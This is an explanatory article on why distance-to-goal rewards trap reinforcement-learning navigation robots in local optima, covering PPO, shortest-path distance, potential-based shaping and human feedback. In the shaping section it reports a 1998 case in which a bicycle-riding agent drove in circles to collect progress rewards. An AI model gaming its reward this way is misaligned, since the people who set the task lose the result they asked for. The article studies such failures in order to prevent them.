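# Distance-to-goal rewards in robot navigation: the local optima they create and whether human feedback removes them

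## Reinforcement learning for reaching a goal

Reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. The system acts, a program scores the result with a number called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the system's behaviour to make high scores more common. In robot navigation, the task is usually to reach a place, and the simplest reward is a point for getting there. To speed up learning, designers often add a reward for getting closer. This works well in open space, but if the only route first leads away from the goal, it can teach a robot to stop at a dead end.

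### One robot in one room

Suppose a wheeled robot has to cross a room to its charging dock. The *state* is a complete description of the situation, including where the robot is, which way it faces, and where the furniture and the dock are. A real robot seldom has access to the full state, so it relies on an *observation*, a partial view of the state from its camera or range sensor. An *action* is what the robot does in one time step, such as rolling forward ten centimetres or turning left.

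The *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state. *Part 1* of OpenAI's introduction to reinforcement learning distinguishes deterministic policies, which always pick the same action in the same state, from stochastic ones, which give each action a probability. Stochastic policies matter more here because a robot can learn what alternative actions are worth only by trying them. For example, a robot that rolls forward with probability 0.7 and turns with probability 0.3 will sometimes try turning. In current work the policy is normally a neural network, and training changes the network's weights. The robot together with its policy is the *agent*.

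An *episode* is one attempt at the task, from the starting position until the robot docks or runs out of time. Researchers also say "trajectory", "rollout" or "run". The *return* is the sum of the rewards that follow from some moment on, usually with later rewards counting for less. The *discount factor*, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

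Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with a discount factor γ of 0.99 and a single reward of 1 at the goal. An agent that arrives in 15 steps earns 0.99¹⁵, or 0.86, and one that takes 17 steps earns 0.84, so the shorter route is slightly better. The discount factor also determines how much distant rewards count. A reward 100 steps away retains 37% of its value at γ = 0.99 but well under 1% at γ = 0.95. A low discount factor therefore puts a robot that faces a long detour at a disadvantage, even without other problems.

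The *value function* gives the return the robot can expect from a state if it follows its policy from there on, so value depends on the policy as well as the state. A position one metre from the dock has a high value for a robot that drives straight in and a low one for a robot that spins in place. The *advantage* of an action is how much better it is than the policy's average behaviour in the same state. Both quantities also depend on the discount factor γ. Murphy shows this with a short corridor that has a reward of 1 at one end. With γ = 0.9, a step from the middle cell towards the goal is worth more than a step away from it, but with γ = 1 the two are worth the same, because the agent can still reach the goal eventually after stepping away.

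### How PPO makes good behaviour more likely

Many experiments on distance rewards use proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO is a policy-gradient method, which means it adjusts the policy's weights directly, in the direction that should raise the return.

Training goes in rounds. The robot follows its current policy for a while, and the program records every state, action and reward. The algorithm then estimates the advantage of each recorded action by comparing what followed with what the value function had predicted. Actions that turned out better than average become more probable in the states where the robot took them, and actions that turned out worse become less probable. The robot sets out again with the altered policy and collects fresh data. In symbols, the direction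 of change is

$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}\left[\hat A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log p_t\right]$$

where θ stands for the network's weights, p for the probability that the policy gives to the action recorded at step t, and  for its estimated advantage. The gradient term is the change of weights that would make the action more likely. The advantage decides whether to go that way or the opposite way, and how far. The symbol Ê is an average over the recorded steps.

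PPO also removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction in each round. With the usual setting of 0.2, if an action had probability 0.30 and did well, raising its probability improves the objective only up to 0.36. If it did badly, lowering its probability improves the objective only down to 0.24. Schulman and colleagues tested versions of the algorithm on seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The version with this limit averaged 0.82, while the version with no limit averaged −0.39, largely because it did very badly on one task.

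Small steps make learning steadier, but they also keep the policy close to what the robot already does. The formula imposes a stricter limit because it averages only over actions the robot took. If no recorded episode went round the sofa, no term in the sum favours that route, however short it is. The probability of an untried action can still drift upwards without any data favouring it, since probabilities must add up to one and a network tends to treat similar states alike.

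Success then depends on *exploration*, which means trying actions that do not currently look best in order to find better ones. As OpenAI's *Proximal Policy Optimization* explains, PPO explores only by sampling from its latest policy, which usually grows less random as training pushes it to exploit rewards it has already found. It may then settle in a *local optimum*, behaviour that no small change improves although a very different behaviour would earn more. Wang, He and colleagues (2019) reached the same conclusion when they analysed PPO's exploration, and they found the risk greatest when training starts from a bad policy. Murphy lists convergence to a local optimum as a strength of policy-gradient methods, which is fair because some rival methods may not converge at all, but there is no guarantee of which optimum they reach. Schulman and colleagues mention an optional bonus for randomness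 to sustain exploration, but they did not use it in their comparison on the seven robotics tasks.

### A reward for arriving and a reward for getting closer

Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Keeping Your Distance*, write out both rewards in a standard form. Let d(s, g) be the distance between the robot's state s and the goal g, and let δ be the radius within which the robot counts as having arrived. The *sparse reward* is

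$$r(s,g) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } d(s,g) \le \delta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A reward given only for reaching the goal is easy to specify and hard to misread, but the robot may never receive it. An untrained robot moves more or less at random, and if it never comes within δ of the dock, every episode returns zero. No action then looks better than any other, so the algorithm has nothing to reinforce. If the robot chooses among four moves at random and only one route, 20 moves long, reaches the dock within the time limit, it will succeed about once in a trillion episodes.

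In easier rooms, a sparse reward is sometimes enough. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained PPO agents on a nine-by-nine grid with a reward only at the goal, slightly larger for quick arrivals. When a wall with one gap crossed the grid and the agent could see a seven-by-seven area, all ten training runs learned the task. When lava replaced the wall and a wrong step ended the episode, average final success fell to 76% and one run in ten never learned. In most of the late failures, the agent ran out of time without finding the gap rather than dying in the lava.

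The usual answer is the *distance reward*, which rises as the distance falls:

$$\tilde r(s,g) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } d(s,g) \le \delta \\ -d(s,g) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the reward is minus the distance to the dock, the robot gets −4 at four metres and −3 at three metres. Even random movements then produce differences in reward, so the algorithm can start learning from the first episode. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), explains that designers use minus the distance to replace the arrival-only reward, which is very inefficient to learn from. The change also takes almost no extra work. Trott and colleagues point out that the designer already needs the distance to decide whether the robot has arrived, and that a state with the highest possible distance reward still reaches the goal.

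Distance-to-goal rewards vary in when the robot receives them. Trott and colleagues mostly gave the reward once, at the end of the episode. *Think before Go* (2026), on robots that must find the place shown in a photograph, describes a reward at each step for the reduction in distance to the goal since the previous step. Without discounting, these reductions add up to the starting distance minus the final distance, so both distance rewards rank episodes with the same start by how near the robot ends up to the goal. The second design also includes a sparse reward of five points for coming within a metre of the goal, and five more for also facing within 25 degrees of the right direction.

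How much the distance term helps depends on the task. *What Matters in RL-Based Methods for Object-Goal Navigation?* (2025) compares two rewards for robots that search for a given kind of object: one that included progress towards the object, and one that rewarded only success and subtracted a small penalty per step. The progress term helped modestly, raising the success rate by 0.8% and a measure that also accounts for path length by 2.5%.

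### Straight-line and shortest-path distance

When a wall stands between the robot and the dock, "distance" can mean two things. The *straight-line distance* (also called Euclidean distance) ignores the wall. The *shortest-path distance* (also called geodesic distance) is the length of the shortest route the robot can travel. In an empty room, the two are equal.

Suppose the dock is three metres straight ahead of the robot, and a thin wall crosses the room halfway there. The wall runs from the left side of the room to a gap two metres to the robot's right. If we treat the robot as a point, the two distances are as follows.

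| Robot's position | Straight-line distance to dock | Shortest-path distance to dock |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3.0 m | 5.0 m |
| Against the wall, facing the dock | 1.5 m | 4.5 m |
| At the end of the wall, in the gap | 2.5 m | 2.5 m |

The second and third rows show that when a robot standing against the wall moves sideways to the gap, it gets two metres closer to the goal by the shortest path but one metre further away in a straight line. A reward based on straight-line distance therefore penalises the only move that helps. *Language-Guided Hierarchical Locomotion for Small-Scale Bipedal Robots* (2026) describes this outcome in a maze, where a small walking robot given a straight-line reward walks towards the goal and presses against the nearest wall.

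Designers still use straight-line distance for practical reasons. Khabibullaev and Dandekar note that it is easy to compute and needs no map of the walls, whereas shortest-path distance does. On a grid, shortest-path distance is simple to compute with a breadth-first search, which starts at the goal and numbers the neighbouring free cells 1, their free neighbours 2, and so on outwards. A simulator always has the map this requires, but a robot in an unfamiliar building may not. The map can be needed only during training, however. Khabibullaev and Dandekar used theirs only to compute training rewards, and the agent itself saw just its immediate surroundings.

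### What a person can add

A person watching the robot push against the wall sees the problem at once and can communicate it in several ways. *Evaluative feedback* is a judgement that an action or a run was good or bad. *Corrective feedback* is an indication of what the robot should have done instead, or in which direction it should change. A *preference* is a choice of the better of two runs.

Some papers treat preferences as a form of evaluative feedback, including *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) and *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025), a survey of robots that learn from human teachers. Separating preferences from ratings is more useful here, because a rating can mark a single run as bad, while a preference only ranks it against another run, which may have ended at the same wall.

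The kinds of feedback also differ in how much information they give. According to the survey, evaluative feedback gives only limited guidance about the best behaviour, so the robot has to rely more on its own exploration. For example, a person who says "go right" tells the robot where the gap is, while one who only marks "pressing against the wall" as bad does not.

Many experiments use *simulated feedback*, which a program produces in place of a person. In the experiments of Metz and colleagues, for instance, the program computed ratings from the true reward and took corrections from agents that had already learned the task. Simulated feedback is easy to produce and repeat, but it relies on information that a human teacher might get wrong, so success with it is weaker evidence that a method works with people.

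Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) write in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that human experts can make training more efficient by guiding agents that are stuck in local optima. They make this claim in passing, in a review of earlier work, and cite a single study for it. Feedback might also make training more efficient by speeding up a robot that would have reached the goal anyway, or by correcting a reward that favours the wrong place. Neither would show that feedback frees a robot whose training has already settled on a dead end, so it remains an open question whether feedback can reliably do this when a distance reward led the robot there.

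## How a distance reward creates a local optimum

Researchers often say a robot is stuck in a local optimum when it ends every episode against the same wall. The phrase can refer to the spot where the robot stands, the policy that takes it there, or the training that produced the policy. The distinction matters because carrying the robot around the wall changes its position but not its policy, so it will drive back to the same place in the next episode.

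### A place, a policy and a set of starting policies

A *local minimum of distance* is a place from which every short move leads further from the goal. *Branching Time Active Inference* (2021) uses a slightly looser definition for mazes: a cell, other than the exit, with no neighbouring cell closer to the exit. Local minima depend only on the map and the designer's distance measure, so they exist before training starts. In the room with the dock behind a wall, the spot facing the dock is a local minimum by straight-line distance but not by shortest-path distance. An agent can leave a local minimum if it looks far enough ahead. In one of the paper's mazes, an agent that plans by simulating its own future moves starts in a local minimum. With 10 or 15 planning iterations it never left, but with more it could foresee that leaving would eventually bring it closer to the exit.

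A *local optimum*, by contrast, is a policy that no small change improves, and it can occur without a wall. *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (Bhandari and Russo, 2019) gives an example with two states, left and right. Staying left costs 1 per step, staying right costs nothing, and each switch costs 2. If the discount factor is above 1/2, the best plan is to go right and stay there. However, the policy's only adjustable number is the probability of choosing right, which is the same in both states. If that probability is near zero, an agent that moves right will almost certainly move back on the next step. The two switches cost 4 in total, while staying left for both steps would have cost 2. A small increase in the probability therefore raises the cost, so training pushes the probability down to zero, although the best value is one.

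A *basin of attraction* is the set of starting policies from which training ends at a particular local optimum. Trott and colleagues call a local optimum stable if, for every policy in some basin, further training makes the positions where the agent ends its episodes converge on that optimum. The basin depends on the learning algorithm as well as on the room and the reward, so one training run can get stuck in a dead end that another avoids.

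### The fork example

Suppose a robot starts at a fork, at a straight-line distance of 5 from its goal. One branch is short and stops at a wall, at distance 2. The other is a long detour, which first leads away to distance 7 and then comes round to the goal. The robot takes the dead end with probability 1 − p and stops at distance 2. With probability p it enters the detour, and from there it either reaches the goal, with probability q, or stops at distance 7. At the end of the episode it receives 1 if it is at the goal and minus its distance otherwise. Its expected reward is

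$$J = (1-p)(-2) + p\,[\,q\cdot 1 + (1-q)(-7)\,] = -2 + p\,(8q-5)$$

The slope of the expected reward in p is 8q − 5. Training makes the detour more common when this slope is positive and rarer when it is negative. The slope changes sign at q = 5/8, so the robot learns to abandon the detour unless it already completes it more than 62.5% of the time.

The reward ranks the outcomes correctly, with 1 for reaching the goal and −2 for the dead end. But early in training the policy usually fails to complete the detour, and failing there scores lower than taking the dead end. If p is 0.5 and q is 0.1, episodes that enter the detour average −6.2, compared with −2 for the dead end. The overall average is −4.1, so the detour has an advantage of −2.1 and the dead end has one of +2.1. PPO therefore makes the detour less likely. If each round of training cut its probability by 20%, the largest cut that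 PPO's usual setting encourages, the detour would fall from one episode in two to fewer than one in a thousand after 28 rounds.

The threshold has a simple general form. If the dead end lies at distance a, failed attempts at the detour stop at distance b, and the goal is worth R, the detour pays when

$$q > \frac{b-a}{b+R}$$

The fork's distance from the goal does not appear in 8q − 5, because the 5 is 7 minus 2. A detour that leads further from the goal is harder to learn. With b = 20, the robot would need to succeed 86% of the time. A larger reward for arriving lowers the threshold but never removes it. With R = 100 and b = 7, it is still 4.7%, which may be far above what an untrained robot manages. Suppose the detour takes 14 steps, 13 of them after the robot has entered it, and any wrong step ends the attempt. Once it has entered, a robot that gets each step right half the time completes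 the detour once in 8,192 tries. To reach the 62.5% threshold, it would have to get each step right 96.4% of the time.

The robot also improves at the detour while it is still trying it, so the outcome depends on a race between p and q. The slope of the expected reward in q is 8p, which means that the robot learns to complete the detour only as fast as it enters it. If training moves both probabilities directly along their slopes, at the same rate, then

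$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(p+q-\tfrac58\right) = 8\left(p+q-\tfrac58\right)$$

If p + q starts above 0.625, the sum keeps growing and the robot ends up at the goal. Starting policies with a sum below 0.625 form the dead end's basin of attraction, where the sum shrinks and the robot ends up at the dead end. From p = 0.5 and q = 0.05, the robot stops taking the detour when q has risen to about 0.34. From p = 0.5 and q = 0.2, p falls to 0.26 before q passes 0.625 and p recovers. A researcher who watched only p would at first see a decline in both runs.

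In a neural network, the probability of the detour normally never reaches exactly zero, so a late recovery is possible in principle, but it may not come within any reasonable amount of training. Suppose a single weight controls each of the two probabilities through the logistic function, which keeps them strictly between 0 and 1. Starting again from p = 0.5 and q = 0.05, p falls to about 1 in 47,000 before q passes 0.625. A round of a few thousand episodes would then usually give the robot no detours to learn from.

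The trap depends on where episodes begin. Bhandari and Russo show that policy-gradient training has no bad local optima in a task with finitely many states and actions, provided that the policy can set its probabilities separately in each state and that episodes start often enough in all the places the best policy visits. The fork task doesn't meet the last condition because every episode starts at the fork. If one episode in a hundred started inside the detour, the robot would keep practising it even at p = 0. Its success rate would eventually pass 62.5%, and the slope in p would turn positive. This assumes exact slopes, whereas a real robot has to estimate them from a limited number of episodes.

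### The same fork under a sparse reward

Under the sparse reward, the robot's expected reward is pq. Its slope in p is q, which is never negative, so on average training never discourages the detour. But the slope is tiny at first. A robot that tries the detour half the time (p = 0.5) and completes it once in 8,192 tries (q = 1/8,192) succeeds about once in 16,000 episodes.

*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) analyzes an extreme case of this, a chain of H + 2 states with four actions in each state and a single reward at the far end. It proves that if the probability of the correct action is below 1/4 in every state, the slope on long chains is at most (1/3) to the power H/4, which is less than 10⁻⁷¹ for H = 600. The bound holds even if the algorithm can calculate the slope exactly. A slope near zero can therefore mean that a policy is almost perfect or that it never gets near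 the reward.

An experiment in *Reinforcement Learning with Goal-Distance Gradient* (2020) shows both kinds of failure. The agent could reach a trap near the goal in at most 10 moves, but needed more than 80 to reach the goal itself. With a distance reward, the agent went into the trap and stayed there. With a sparse reward, it kept exploring but never got closer to the goal than the trap. The experiment used only one environment, but the results match the fork calculation. They also suggest that the problem is not limited to PPO, because the agent was trained with DDPG, which learns the value of actions from stored experience and so works quite differently.

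### When the dead end really is the best answer

Now suppose the robot receives minus its distance to the goal after every step, and the episode ends early if it reaches the goal. The dead end is 3 steps away. The robot passes through distances 4, 3 and 2 on the way there, then stays and receives −2 for each remaining step, so its total reward over an episode of H steps is −(2H + 3). The 14 steps of the detour have distances 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 6, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, so the total reward for a perfect run is −65.

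If the episode lasts fewer than 31 steps, stopping at the dead end earns more total reward than a perfect detour. Stopping there is then the true optimum, so the fault lies in the reward and not in the robot's learning. In longer episodes a completed detour earns more, but the robot can still abandon the detour because its attempts fail too often. The table assumes that a failed attempt stops at the first point at distance 7 and stays there until the episode ends.

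| Episode length | Cost of the dead end | Cost of a completed detour | Success rate at which the detour breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 43 | 65 | None |
| 31 steps | 65 | 65 | 100% |
| 50 steps | 103 | 65 | 86% |
| 100 steps | 203 | 65 | 78% |
| 200 steps | 403 | 65 | 75% |

The threshold stays above 71% however long the episode is. In this example, giving the distance reward at every step is always worse for the detour than giving it once at the end.

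Discounting makes the reward even worse, because the detour increases the distance penalty at first and reduces it only later. With a discount factor of 0.99, the detour is better than staying at the dead end only in episodes of 35 steps or more. With a factor of 0.95, the total discounted penalty is about 51 for a perfect detour and about 43 for staying at the dead end forever, so the detour isn't better in an episode of any length.

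A robot may stop at a wall because its reward is wrong or because it is stuck in a local optimum under a correct reward. The behavior looks the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. If the reward is wrong, the dead end scores higher than reaching the goal, so better exploration won't help and the designer has to change the reward, the time limit or the discount factor. (A reward that adds a bonus for each approach but subtracts nothing for retreating is also wrong, since the robot can raise its score by going in circles.) If the reward is correct, exploration can help the robot find a higher-scoring route to the goal. To tell the cases apart, a designer can use the training reward to score one successful run, perhaps one driven by a person. If the run scores higher than the dead end, the reward ranks the two correctly, although its shape may still have led the robot into the dead end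 during training.

### The warped track and the mazes

Trott and colleagues trained agents with PPO in mazes, giving a distance reward only at the end of each episode and without discounting. Reaching the goal therefore always scored highest, so the failures they found came from learning rather than from a reward that favored the wrong behavior.

Trott and colleagues' simplest example is a distorted circular track, where two points can be close in a straight line but far apart along the track. The agent sees its position, moves along the track for five steps, and receives a reward based on where it ends up. From the starting position, the reward first improves towards a point that is near the goal in a straight line but is not the goal. During training, the agent's final positions gathered around that point and stayed there. When Trott and colleagues added a hand-designed bonus for ending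 up away from that point, the agent quickly learned to reach the goal. The track and the task had not changed, so the original reward had kept the agent from reaching a goal it was capable of reaching. Designing the bonus required knowing where the local optimum was, so they developed Sibling Rivalry, a method that estimates its location from the agent's behaviour.

The same thing happened in a larger maze, ten units by ten, where the agent knew its own coordinates and the goal's but could not see the walls. PPO with the distance reward failed in all five runs, and the agent consistently settled in a corridor at the top of the maze. PPO also failed with this reward when a simulated four-legged robot had to get from one end of a U-shaped maze to the other. Trott and colleagues put all the goals at the far end because practising on nearer goals makes the task considerably easier. In the fork,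 such practice raises q before the robot has stopped trying the detour. They also varied the length of the arms in a simpler U-shaped maze, and in the longest version almost every point had a worse distance reward than the dead end.

In *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments*, Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary PPO agents, given enough training, could solve the standard U-shaped maze and two larger ones, even with a wall in the way. They then built a G-shaped maze, in which the agent starts close to the goal on the other side of a wall and first has to move away. Ordinary agents failed there in all ten runs, and extra rewards for speed in each direction did not help. These results do not contradict the failures in Trott and colleagues' U-shaped maze, because the robots, amount of training and task details differed. But they show that the presence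 of a local minimum of distance in a map is not enough to predict whether training will fail.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar raise a further doubt about the maze results. Because Trott and colleagues mostly gave the distance reward at the end of the episode, it is hard to tell whether the agents failed because straight-line distance doesn't account for walls or because the reward came so late. The track experiment only partly answers this. It shows that the shape of the reward mattered, since the bonus also came at the end, but not whether giving the same distance reward at every step would have worked.

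### A local optimum without walls

Trott and colleagues' bit-flipping task has no obstacles. The agent moves around a grid of 13 by 13 pixels, all off at the start, and can switch the pixel it stands on. It has 50 steps to reproduce a target picture, which it can see. The distance is the number of wrong pixels. The agent never has to increase this distance to succeed, because walking to a wrong pixel leaves it unchanged and switching that pixel reduces it by one.

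PPO agents trained with the distance reward nevertheless made no progress. Early in training, the agent switches pixels more or less at random, and most of the pixels it turns on should have stayed off. If the target has 20 pixels on, a random switch at the start is right 12% of the time, so it increases the distance by about 0.76 on average. The agent quickly learns not to switch anything, so it can't find out which switches would have been right. In a construction task in the video game Minecraft, where the distance was the number of wrong blocks, agents similarly stopped placing blocks within about 1,000 episodes.

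Trott and colleagues rightly put "local optima" in quotation marks here. A policy that never switches a pixel is not strictly a local optimum among all possible policies, because a slightly higher chance of switching only the right pixels would improve it. But the network can't at first tell right pixels from wrong ones, and its early experience makes it less likely to switch any of them. The problem comes from the starting policies and the data they produce, not from dead ends in the task itself.

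DQN, an algorithm that forces the agent to try random actions now and then, gradually learned to draw the pictures when it received the distance reward at every step. It never learned when the reward came only at the end. Random actions were therefore not enough by themselves, which somewhat supports Khabibullaev and Dandekar's doubt about the mazes.

### Robots that get stuck without learning

Robots got stuck behind obstacles long before anyone trained them with distance rewards. Many use a *reactive planner*, which chooses each movement from the current sensor readings. In a common design, the potential field, the goal pulls the robot, obstacles push it away, and the robot moves in the direction of the combined force. If the goal is straight behind a wide wall, the two forces can cancel. Suppose the pull has strength 1 and the wall pushes back with strength 0.04/x² at a distance of x metres.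 The forces balance at 0.2 metres, and the robot stops there. If it drifts a little to one side, the goal's pull brings it back.

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that such planners in effect perform gradient descent, moving step by step down a landscape whose lowest point is the goal. They get stuck at other low points, typically inside U-shaped obstacles or in narrow corridors, where repulsion from the walls can cancel the attraction to the goal. This is mathematically similar to a policy getting stuck at a local optimum, except that the planner adjusts the robot's position, while training adjusts the policy's weights to increase expected reward. The planner doesn't learn, so it gets stuck on its first attempt and in the same way each time it starts from the same place.

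How often this happens depends heavily on the obstacles. In *Multi-UAV Formation Cooperative Obstacle Avoidance and Adaptive Shape Deformation Control* (2026), a simulated group of drones met U-shaped traps that opened towards its starting point. The combined force fell to zero inside the first trap and the success rate was 0%, but the course was designed to make the method fail. Fixed potential fields solved 55% of the 100 more varied navigation problems in *Resolving Conflicts Where and When They Arise* (2026), and failed where obstacles with hollows created local minima.

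Meijer, Pantic and colleagues (2024), in *Pushing the Limits of Reactive Planning*, tested a more refined planner in three-dimensional scans of two real homes. The start and the goal were at least three metres apart and out of sight of each other. The planner reached the goal in 56% of runs in one home and 60% in the other. They then trained a neural network that used only current sensor readings to predict the direction of the shortest path, which raised the rates to 68% and 74%. Some of the remaining failures happened because the sensors could not detect which way round an obstacle was open.

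A planner stuck in a local minimum is easier to free than a trained policy, because only the robot's position has to change. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* mentions a small random "jiggle", which can move the robot out of a shallow minimum. A jiggle of the same size would not help the trained robot in the fork's dead end, because its policy would drive it back. The book also describes a planner that spreads a wave from the goal across a grid, which guarantees that the goal is the only minimum. On an ordinary grid, this gives the same numbers as the breadth-first search for shortest-path distance. Using those numbers as a reward removes the false minima from the map but does not guarantee that a robot will learn, because the bit-flipping agents failed on a task that had no false minima.

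## Potential-based shaping and the choice of distance

A designer can repair a distance reward in two ways. The first is to keep the straight-line distance but use potential-based shaping, which structures the shaping rewards so that they cannot change which policy is best. The second is to measure distance along a route the robot can actually travel. Many studies make both changes at once, so it is often hard to tell which one helped.

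### The shaping theorem

Rewarding progress towards a goal can keep an agent from reaching it, even on a straight road. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) give the example of a bicycle on a row of positions leading to a goal with a reward of 100. Each step has a reward of −1. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for every forward step, so a forward step gives 2 while a backward step still gives −1. Going forward and back now gains 1 every two steps, and after a little over 200 steps the total exceeds the total for riding to the goal. Klassen also quotes a real case from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a learning agent for driving a bicycle towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. The agent drove in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

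*Potential-based shaping* prevents such loops by charging for the way back. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following reward to each step from s to the next state s′:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Suppose the bicycle's potential rises by 3 with each position forward and there is no discounting. Shaping then adds 3 to the reward for a forward step and subtracts 3 from the reward for a backward step. These changes cancel when the bicycle goes forward and back, so the total reward is −2, the same as without shaping.

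Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that adding a potential-based shaping reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged, whatever potential the designer chooses. They also proved that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling it, may make a poor policy optimal unless the designer can assume something more about the task.

The reason is that the added rewards nearly all cancel. Over an episode of T steps, they sum to

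$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

When the shaping rewards are summed over an episode, the potential of every state between the first and the last appears twice, with a plus sign when the robot enters the state and a minus sign when it leaves. These terms cancel, so the sum telescopes. If the last state has zero potential, only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the robot can't influence it because it depends only on where the episode began. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, and the ranking of policies stays the same. Klassen points out that nearly optimal policies also remain nearly optimal for this reason.

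In episodic tasks, the guarantee holds only if the potential is zero at terminal states, a condition that is easy to miss. Khabibullaev and Dandekar credit it to Grzes (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*.

### The fork example with shaping

In the fork example with a sparse reward of 1 at the goal, no discounting, and a potential equal to minus the straight-line distance, the robot starts at distance 5, so its starting potential is −5. Its total reward depends on whether the designer sets the potential to zero when time runs out.

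| How the episode ends | Sparse reward only | Shaping, potential always zero at the end | Shaping, time-out keeps its potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the goal | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| In the dead end | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| In a failed detour | 0 | 5 | −2 |

If the potential is zero at the end of every episode, shaping adds 5 whatever the robot does. The expected reward is then 5 + pq. Its slope in p is q, the same as under the sparse reward, so on average training no longer discourages the detour.

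If a time-out keeps its potential, shaping adds 5 minus the final distance, and the expected reward becomes

$$J = (1-p)\cdot 3 + p\,[\,6q - 2(1-q)\,] = 3 + p\,(8q-5)$$

The slope is again 8q − 5, and the threshold is still 62.5%. The designer's new reward is the same as the original distance reward, apart from a constant.

Whether the final state at a time-out should keep its potential depends on how the learning algorithm handles the time-out. Some algorithms add the estimated value of that state to the return, as if the episode had continued. Shaping lowers this estimate by the state's potential, which cancels the potential already in the return, so keeping it is correct. If the algorithm instead treats the time-out as the end of the task, nothing cancels the potential and the designer has to set it to zero.

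Discounting makes the mistake less serious in long episodes. Khabibullaev and Dandekar kept the potential at time-outs in their own experiments, but their discount factor of 0.99 had reduced it to about 4% of its value by the 324-step limit. After 50 steps, 61% would have remained.

### Why the best policy may still go unlearned

The theorem guarantees that potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but not that training will find that policy. In the fork example, correct shaping only restores the gradient of the sparse reward, which is tiny for an untrained robot.

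Shaping does change when the rewards arrive, which can help or hurt. PPO gives most weight to the next few steps when it evaluates an action, and an untrained value function does not yet account for the potential. In the fork, the three steps to the dead end each give a reward of 1, while the first four steps of the detour give a total of −2. A robot in the dead end will receive another 2, and a robot that fails at distance 7 will receive another 7, but only when the episode ends. Early in training, a straight-line potential can therefore make the dead end more probable even though both branches give the same total shaping reward. Khabibullaev and Dandekar show that the effect vanishes once the value function has fully learned to predict the shaping rewards, but by then the robot may have stopped trying the detour.

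*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) examines Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the return for each action in each state. It compares a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with the potential added to its estimates. Given the same experiences, the two learners change their estimates by the same amounts. They also choose actions with the same probabilities if their choices depend only on the differences between estimates, as they do in most common methods. A potential therefore acts as an initial guess at the returns, so a poorly chosen potential starts the learner with poor estimates.

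Such a guess can keep a robot in the dead end. Suppose the robot always takes the action with the highest estimate, replaces each old estimate entirely with the new one, and uses a discount factor of 0.99. In the dead end at distance 2, every action starts with an estimate of −2. The robot presses against the wall, stays where it is, and updates the estimate for pressing to 0.99 × (−2), or −1.98. Pressing now looks better than moving back, so the robot presses again, and the estimate rises further. If the designer adds 10 to every potential, all actions in the dead end start at 8. After the robot presses against the wall, the estimate for pressing drops to 7.92, so moving back looks better and the robot tries it.

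Wiewiora cites earlier work showing that the time needed to find the goal for the first time can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions if the initial estimates are too low, but grows only polynomially if they are too high and actions have predictable effects. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, derive how shifting the potential by a constant can make shaping more effective without changing which states it favours.

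The best potential is the optimal value function. As Klassen explains, the optimal value after shaping is then zero in every state. This would make learning easy because the robot would need to look only one step ahead to find the best action. Nobody knows the optimal value function in advance, but distance can approximate it. If the only reward is at the goal and each step covers the same distance, the optimal value depends only on the number of steps in the shortest route. Shortest-path distance ranks positions by this number, whereas straight-line distance may not.

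The experiments of Ng and colleagues could not reveal this difference. Khabibullaev and Dandekar note that the grids had no walls, so the distance that ignored walls was also the shortest-path distance. According to Klassen, the agent crossed an open grid from one corner to the other, with each move going as intended 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. The potential estimated the moves still needed by dividing the number of grid cells to the goal, counted along rows and columns, by 0.8. Shaping reduced learning time substantially.

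### Measuring the distance along the route

In the fork, the detour takes 14 steps, and the dead end is 3 steps down the other branch. Measured along the route, the dead end is therefore 17 steps from the goal, further away than the fork itself. Suppose a failed attempt at the detour stops after five steps, with nine still to go. If the robot receives minus its shortest-path distance at the end of the episode, or 1 at the goal, its expected reward is

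$$J = (1-p)(-17) + p\,[\,q - 9(1-q)\,] = -17 + p\,(8+10q)$$

The slope, 8 + 10q, is positive for every q. Even a robot that never completes the detour learns to enter it, because failing there leaves it closer to the goal than the dead end does. This holds wherever on the detour the robot fails, since every point on it is at most 13 steps from the goal.

Shortest-path distance also works if the robot receives the reward after every step, a case in which straight-line distance could make the dead end optimal. With shortest-path distance, a robot on the detour is closer to the goal after every step than one in the dead end, so the detour earns more total reward whatever the episode length or discount factor.

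With correct potential-based shaping, however, the potential is zero at the end of every episode, and the slope in p is q for any potential, including one based on shortest-path distance. Switching to shortest-path distance therefore changes only the early learning signals, which then point into the detour. That may be enough, but finding out requires an experiment.

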